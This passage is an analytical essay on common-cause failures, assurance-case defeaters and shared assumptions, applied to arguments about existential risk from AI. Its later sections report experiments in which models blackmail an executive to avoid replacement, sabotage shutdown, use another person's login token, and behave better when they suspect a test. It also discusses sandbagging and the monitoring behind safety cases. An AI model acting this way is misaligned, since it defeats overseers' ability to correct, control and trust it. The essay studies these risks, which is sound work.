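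If engineers know what could make two components fail together, they can add that cause to the fault tree. If they don't, they can use a common-cause factor, which in its simplest form is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables an identical one. Suppose that each of two pumps fails 1% of the time, and that 5% of those failures have a cause that stops both. The chance that both fail is then about 0.0005 + 0.0095², or 6 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent.

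The factor is useful because nobody has to name the cause. Engineers can estimate it from past failures of similar equipment, but an assessor of extinction risk has no such record. She also can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed. Her best option is probably to add a row for such an assumption and mark it as needed by every line. If she gives it a 5% chance of being false, the chance that every line fails rises from 0.025 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025, or about 0.074. The 5% is a guess, but it is better than leaving out the row, which treats the chance as zero.

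### Attacks from outside

People who did not write the lines of argument may notice some of the missing assumptions. Dewar suggests giving outsiders the list of assumptions with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages them to add what seems obvious to them. He says people have found some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

It helps only if someone takes the additions seriously. Dewar also describes a group of American officers who met in 1940 to consider what might lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea.

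Safety engineers have tried to make such objections harder to dismiss. They write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and call an objection to it a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as the loss of a similar dam in a smaller flood.
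- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a tree that sheltered the rain gauge.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow from the premises. For example, the spillway might be able to carry any flood, but a landslide into the reservoir could still send a wave over the dam.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want engineers to search systematically and to record in the finished case every defeater they have answered. They also want most of the reasoning to be deductive, so that any remaining doubt is about a stated premise or a piece of evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a further precaution against confirmation bias, which is to build a counter-case for the opposite claim.

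The attackers could start on a shared assumption by supposing that it is false. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which an important assumption has already failed and exploring what follows. People then spend less time debating whether the failure is likely and more time working out what it would change. The attackers of the dam argument would imagine that the builders had saved money on stone, and ask how much of each line of argument would still hold.

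In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that, in practice, people often look for defeaters ad hoc and document them badly. Some of the defeaters they found amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card that records who raised a defeater, what it assumes, when it applies and what risk remains after any remedy.

One of their example cards concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that using several sensors made detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their correlated errors. The engineers had not checked that the sensors would fail separately.

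The same can happen with people. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention two-legged arguments whose legs use the same evidence and differ only in their experts. In the table, both legs would need the same assumptions about the evidence, so the second team could protect against little except faulty reasoning. If the teams also had the same training, they might make the same reasoning errors, as the students in the missile experiment did. A hydrologist, a former builder and someone who has investigated dam failures would probably make better attackers than three more specialists in stone facings.

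### Reporting the remaining doubt

Some objections will have no good answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, engineers must defeat or mitigate each objection, called a "defeater", or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Engineers must also decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.

Counting resolved doubts can be a misleading way to report progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to score an argument by how many of its known defeaters engineers have resolved, and notes that the score doesn't define how much confidence resolving each one adds. In the dam example, if the engineers prove a, b, c and d, they have resolved four of the five doubts about lines 1 and 2, but the chance that both lines fail is still 0.1. If they prove only s, they have resolved one doubt,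 and the chance is 0.036.

People can also manipulate the count. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which somebody lists many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look robust. A list of the remaining defeating sets is harder to pad, because resolving a minor doubt may leave the most likely set unchanged. However, somebody can still leave an assumption out of the table.

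A useful report for the town would therefore identify s as the main weakness of the first two lines and give the chance that every line fails, with and without an allowance for missing assumptions. It could also include three outputs from assumption-based planning. A signpost is a warning that an assumption is failing, such as a wet patch on the dam where the drawings show solid clay. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as repairing the facing. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as installing a siren in the town.

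The result may be unwelcome, so an organisation that commissions a report like the one for the dam should probably agree to publish it before anyone works out the figure. According to NASA's handbook, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. This discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis, and it used qualitative methods until after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

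### Evidence that the tools work

Cut sets follow logically from the table, so they don't need experimental support. The other tools are meant to help people fill in the table and question its entries, but the evidence that they do is much weaker.

Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises assumption-based planning has prevented, so he offers examples. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume a continuing boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar reports that the method typically uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This suggests that the method finds assumptions planners have missed, but it doesn't show that they would still have missed them if they had spent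 the same time rereading their plan without it. Dewar and his colleagues had already accepted in 1993 that nobody could prove the method's worth in the short term, or by following one plan with no competing plan for comparison.

There seems to be no direct evidence that key assumptions checks improve judgement. American intelligence agencies made more use of such structured techniques after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) found little or no evidence about whether particular techniques correct the errors they target.

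The experiments they describe tested other techniques and had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one of two experiments reported in 2000, but had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people compare several explanations against the same evidence. The method reduced confirmation bias only among participants who had never worked in intelligence. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) still complained that nobody had rigorously tested such methods.

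Artner and his colleagues also looked at a small sample of intelligence papers and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is only weak evidence that the techniques widened the range, because analysts who choose them may already be more inclined to consider many outcomes.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) is more positive. Coulthart evaluated twelve techniques using a sample from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the favoured view. The key assumptions check is not among the three. However, Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in their original view. Both findings could be true, since a group may think it has dealt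 with the objections after hearing a token opponent. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which gives some support to the attack in step 6, at least if the attackers sincerely disagree.

In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Use was significantly related to training and to a belief that the techniques were valuable, but not to time pressure, even though many analysts complain that the techniques take too much time.

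Researchers have barely begun to test methods of searching for defeaters. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two examples and left user studies to future work. Others have asked language models to suggest defeaters, as *CoDefeater* (2024) does in two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) considers such methods promising but notes that they cover a limited range and still need human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (July 2026) reported that existing studies had not systematically evaluated the quality of automatically generated assurance-case fragments. Models can produce many objections quickly, but somebody still has to work out which of them would defeat more than one line of argument.

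Coulthart also found that face-to-face collaboration makes people less creative, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. The attackers should therefore probably each write a list of assumptions alone, before they meet or see anyone else's.

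## Arguments about catastrophe from AI, checked for shared assumptions

Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated his premises unusually openly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* so that people could disagree with the core worry about advanced AI one step at a time.

The worry is about AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Such a system might seek power whatever its goal, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. If its goal were wrong, people would try to correct it, and it would have a reason to stop them.

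Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column has rough figures from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
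| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
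| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that begins when someone deploys a system by accident. He treated the result as tentative. Low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities of about 0.1% and 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI alone can't easily explain this. Even if premise 1 were certain, his other figures would give only 7.9%, and adding another two points would still leave the total just under 10%. Presumably he had also become more pessimistic about at least one later premise.

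### Whether many steps bias the answer

Soares thinks 5% is much too low, and he partly blames the format. Cautious people avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. An argument with n steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The bias is worst when one underlying cause affects many steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that governments and companies are incompetent at handling AI. If they are, each of five steps towards disaster has a 95% chance of happening; if not, each has a 30% chance. In either case, the steps are independent of each other. The overall chance of any one step is then 43%. Multiplying the five 43% chances together gives 1.5%, but the correct answer is about 16%, because each step that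 happens makes incompetence more likely. After four steps have happened, governments and companies are almost certainly incompetent, and the fifth step has a 93% chance.

Carlsmith anticipated this. His appendix restates the argument in three premises: that people can build such systems (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise estimate. If his estimates for each step had been biased towards 50%, halving the number of steps should have raised the total a lot. But he admits that the short version does little to rule out the bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent.

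Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. This is some evidence that Carlsmith's figures weren't just a personal quirk. But Shah used the same premises, so any bias in the format would have affected both estimates.

The appendix also restates the argument as a case for survival, but Soares reasonably objects that the restatement has the same bias as the original. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false, so somebody who gives each premise a 50% chance will end up 98% confident of survival. Soares suggests also writing an argument for survival whose premises must all be true. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture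 (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that people might survive even if not all three premises held. If they had a 20% chance of doing so, the total would rise from 22.5% to 38%. Carlsmith had acknowledged the same weakness in his own chain. Multiplying the probabilities of linked premises gives only a minimum, because the conclusion can come true in other ways. Carlsmith's chain therefore gives at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and Soares's at least a 22.5% chance of survival, so both could be right if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere from 5% to 77.5%.

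*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe produces lower risk estimates than asking how it might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely.

The format still explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, a modest difference in the direction he predicted. With the same six premises, Carlsmith got 5%. If Carlsmith had used Soares's figures for premises 3 and 5 and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been 27%.

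Premise 5 depends on how people would react to a serious accident. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get, and points out that the coronavirus pandemic didn't end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but replies that the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed nuclear power policy. He thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

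### Sorting the ten arguments

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list by AI Impacts, warns in a footnote that the arguments often don't concern independent scenarios or use independent evidence. AI Impacts adds on its wiki that some may be different ways of thinking about the same situation.

Six of the ten mainly describe routes to catastrophe:

- Competent agents with the wrong goals take control, as in Carlsmith's argument.
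- People hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control of the future.
- Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
- AI helps one group of people to impose a future that most others would consider terrible.
- AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them.
- Fiercer competition produces results that nobody wants.

The other four are reasons to believe a catastrophe will happen. The first compares AI to a second species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The second is that developers don't understand how their systems work inside, which makes unwanted behaviour more likely. The third is that AI will have very large effects, and large effects generally bring large risks. The fourth is expert opinion, which may partly reflect the other nine arguments.

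The second-species argument gives extra support to the first route rather than adding a new one. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, Carlsmith himself compares building advanced AI to creating a second advanced species. The analogy could fail even if the first route holds. AI Impacts notes that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them, and that human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual brains. If so, the analogy is weaker, but a machine with the wrong goals could still be dangerous.

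The arguments' supporters overlap as well. AI Impacts lists 20 favourable discussions of the arguments, by only 13 people. Carlsmith and Richard Ngo each appear under three arguments. The argument about dangerous technologies is one of the few whose named supporters appear under no other argument, which is weak evidence that it has a partly separate origin.

Two of the counterarguments also share an assumption. They compare AI systems with companies, which outperform individuals but have not taken over the world. Both would be much weaker if companies have stayed under control only because they are made of people.

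### Two arguments without a power-hungry machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any hostile AI or any single transformative advance. Ordinary people have some influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more and more of the work, institutions will need people less. Each decision to replace people may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions could leave people unable to reverse them.

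*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which AI displaces people from paid jobs until they can't afford what they need to live. It classifies this route as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. A developer who tests one system at a time is unlikely to find such a danger, so most of the protection has to come later, from how society adopts AI and provides for people.

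Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on continued progress and on AI eventually being able to replace people across most of society, but not on a sudden leap in ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption, explicitly or not, that technological progress will be uninterrupted.

Forrest Landry's own, more unusual argument, as explained in the sequence *Substrate Needs Convergence*, is that artificial general intelligence would change under evolutionary pressure until it made the Earth uninhabitable for living things. Machines need different conditions from animals and plants, and parts that create conditions in which more such parts can exist would become more common over time, whatever their designers wanted. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with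 many different goals will seek the same useful means, such as power. Landry's process comes from selection acting on a system's parts from outside, rather than from the system pursuing its goals.

Landry asked others for more varied arguments, and he has supplied one. Solving the problem of wrong goals wouldn't defeat it. But it applies only to machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and it concerns the long term, so it adds little to a claim about 2070. Landry also concludes that safe systems of this kind are impossible in principle, which is much harder to establish than that they are unlikely. Selection requires copies that differ, but machines can copy software almost perfectly and check it for errors. Hardware varies more, but Landry would have to show that no method of control could keep up with that variation.

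### The table

Here are the main arguments and what each has to assume:

| Argument | Ability far above human | AI with wrong goals | People keep building and using AI | No correction in time | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking agents | In some fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions handed to AI | In decision-making | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
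| One group imposes its future | No, if the group gets far enough ahead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI speeds up other dangerous technologies | No | No | Until the technology exists | Defences fail | Yes |
| Gradual loss of influence | No, but AI can replace most people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landry's argument | Enough for machines to sustain themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column has the same entry in every row because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Each argument still needs a reason why the kind of harm it describes would be irreversible.

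The column about correction combines several different assumptions. Stopping a system that hides its aims requires somebody to detect the deception, while stopping a gradual loss of influence may require voters and governments to give up a profitable technology whose effects are easy to see. Success at one wouldn't guarantee success at the other.

The assumption that people will keep building and using AI is more genuinely shared. An effective worldwide halt would block almost every route in the table, though it might come too late to stop a weapon that AI had already helped someone invent. Cremer and Kemp criticised the field for treating technological progress as nearly unstoppable, and the table gives that criticism some support.

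For separate routes, however, this shared assumption hardly changes the total risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people continue and, if they do, three routes each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95³), or 11.4%. Ignoring the shared assumption and treating the routes as three independent 4% risks would give 11.5%. The assumption matters much more to a government choosing what to do, because a halt would remove all three risks, while fixing wrong goals might remove only one.

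Shared assumptions also matter more when the arguments support the same route to catastrophe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, one about power-seeking and the other that human-level AI would soon lead to systems far more capable than any person. These are not fully separate grounds for concern, because the second mostly strengthens the first by supporting its premise about ability. If AI systems had harmless goals, great ability alone would not make them seek power.

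### Arguments that the risk is low

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that critics make in the popular media. Two of these arguments don't show that the risk is low.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than warnings of doom. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to speak less about the danger, but it would not be evidence about how large the danger is.

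According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so society can concentrate on those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call the groups' lack of coordination a failing too, but then every technological disaster would be due to human failings, and the argument would no longer support any particular course of action.

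The third argument does bear on probability. Before a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy, let it access weapons and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building one. Others note that the machine would depend on people for electricity and chips.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get past every later checkpoint by hacking, persuading people and copying itself, so only the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, offers much hope. This follows fairly easily if the machine has such abilities from the start, but is much less convincing if AI ability rises gradually and people can practise on weaker systems. To use the first checkpoint, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and cooperate to stop everyone from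 building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, partly because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023, though that is weak evidence about what companies would do after a serious accident.

The checkpoint argument is a chain like Carlsmith's, with the opposite conclusion, and it can mislead in the same way. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people have a 50% chance of failing at each. If the failures were independent, people would fail at all five about 3% of the time. But suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody recognises the danger, in which case people fail at every checkpoint. The chance of failing at all five is then about 30%, even if the chance of failing at any one checkpoint is still 50%.

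Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, instead looks for gaps in the argument about machines with bad goals. She questions whether advanced systems will pursue goals in the relevant sense, whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, and whether intelligence brings as much power as people suppose. The argument needs all of its premises, so any one of these objections could defeat it alone. The objections therefore protect against error better than a chain of checkpoints does. But they don't address the gradual loss of influence or the invention of new weapons, and Grace herself thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

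One support for the same argument comes from attempts to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges for such theorems and argues that they don't establish what the argument needs. If he is right, the claim that AI systems will seek power loses its mathematical support, but experiments could still show that real systems seek power.

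The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they think people can keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, has argued instead that a superintelligent system would care about human values. The two arguments are fairly independent, because hers doesn't assume slow adoption and theirs doesn't assume that machines would care about anyone.

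The checkpoint argument and the case for normal technology both depend on change being slow enough for people to respond, and on people noticing failures while they are still small. AI systems that learned to hide their failures from the people checking them would undermine both arguments. The sceptics' arguments are therefore not obviously more diverse than the arguments they oppose.

Swoboda and colleagues also define existential risk differently from Carlsmith. They take it to mean extinction. Carlsmith loosely follows Toby Ord's definition, though they say he doesn't define the term, and his premises require only that humanity permanently loses power. A good argument that AI won't kill everyone would therefore leave much of his conclusion intact.

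### What recent systems have done

When Carlsmith wrote, he had to rely mostly on reasoning about systems that didn't exist. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes claims that correspond closely to his premises. It found good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of one seeking power because its goals were wrong. Experimenters have since reported behaviour that looks much more like what Carlsmith described.

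In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model reading the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

The sixteen models do not provide sixteen independent pieces of evidence, because one team wrote the scenarios and all the models were trained on similar text. The scenarios left the models few ways to protect themselves other than harmful behaviour, and the training text probably included many stories about machines that turn on their owners. The models could be imitating a familiar plot. Their behaviour could still do harm, since a model imitating a story about blackmail still sends the email, but it would be harder to predict what the same model would do in a situation less like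 a story.

Another experiment shows how researchers can test a rival explanation. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. Later that year, Palisade reported that some newer models still interfered at times despite explicit instructions not to. Confusion therefore explains part of the behaviour but apparently not all of it.

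Some evidence comes from ordinary work rather than from situations designed to tempt a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case from use inside the company. The model needed access to an online service, found a login token that belonged to somebody else, and used it without asking. However, taking a shortcut to finish an assigned task is very different from wanting power.

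These observations support premises 3 and 4 without relying on theorems or analogies, so that support could hold even if Thorstad is right about the mathematics and the comparison with chimpanzees or elephants is useless. They provide much less evidence for premise 5, which concerns systems able to defeat every attempt to stop them.

How much incidents of AI misbehavior should change an estimate of long-term risk depends on how surprising they would be if that risk were low. Suppose they had a 90% chance of appearing by now if the risk is high, and a 50% chance if it is low, because early versions of any technology misbehave. The Bayes factor would be 1.8, enough to raise a 10% chance that the risk is high to about 17%. Someone who thought the incidents almost impossible if the risk is low should raise their estimate much more.

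Extrapolating to more capable systems could be wrong in either direction. Those systems might understand instructions better and stop interfering with shutdowns, or they might misbehave as often but leave fewer traces. An experimenter who sees fewer incidents in each new model can't easily tell which is happening.

### Systems that recognise tests

Developers have the opposite task of showing that a particular system is safe to use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it wouldn't try. These arguments look unlikely to fail together, since a system willing to do harm may still be unable to.

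In practice, all three arguments may rely on tests, and therefore on the assumption that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system could undermine the first argument by deliberately doing badly on a test of its ability to make weapons, the second by holding back while researchers checked whether it could get around the safeguards, and the third by behaving well only when it suspected that somebody was watching.

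In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that they had trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The training reduced o3's rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They acted covertly less often when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more often when the researchers weakened it. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. In an experimental training run, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

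The earlier blackmail experiment gave similar evidence. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results from edited reasoning, because the runs may have differed in other ways that affected both whether the model suspected a test and how it behaved.

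Suppose a system does something dangerous in 5% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see the behaviour in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the rate in real use. A million more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.5% more precisely but would not correct the underestimate. A new version that recognised 99% of tests would appear ten times safer even if it were just as dangerous in real use.

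Newer findings suggest the problem has grown. Anthropic reported that when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results would reveal much without a lot more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

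A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of whether it suspects a test, because it might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention tests out of habit without behaving any differently. Experiments that change a model's suspicion and observe its behaviour are more informative than counts of how often it uses the word "test".

Developers can try to make tests harder for the system to recognise by copying real requests. They can also look for an argument that doesn't depend on tests resembling real use, such as one based on monitoring the system during use or denying it access to anything it could do serious damage with. Suppose three arguments based on tests each have a 10% chance of failing for separate reasons, and there is a 20% chance that the system behaves differently in use, which would defeat all three. The chance that all three fail is just over 20%. Replacing one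 of them with monitoring that has an independent 30% chance of failing would reduce the chance that all three fail to about 6%. But monitoring detects a dangerous action only after the system has begun it, so it protects people only if they can still stop the system before the damage becomes permanent.
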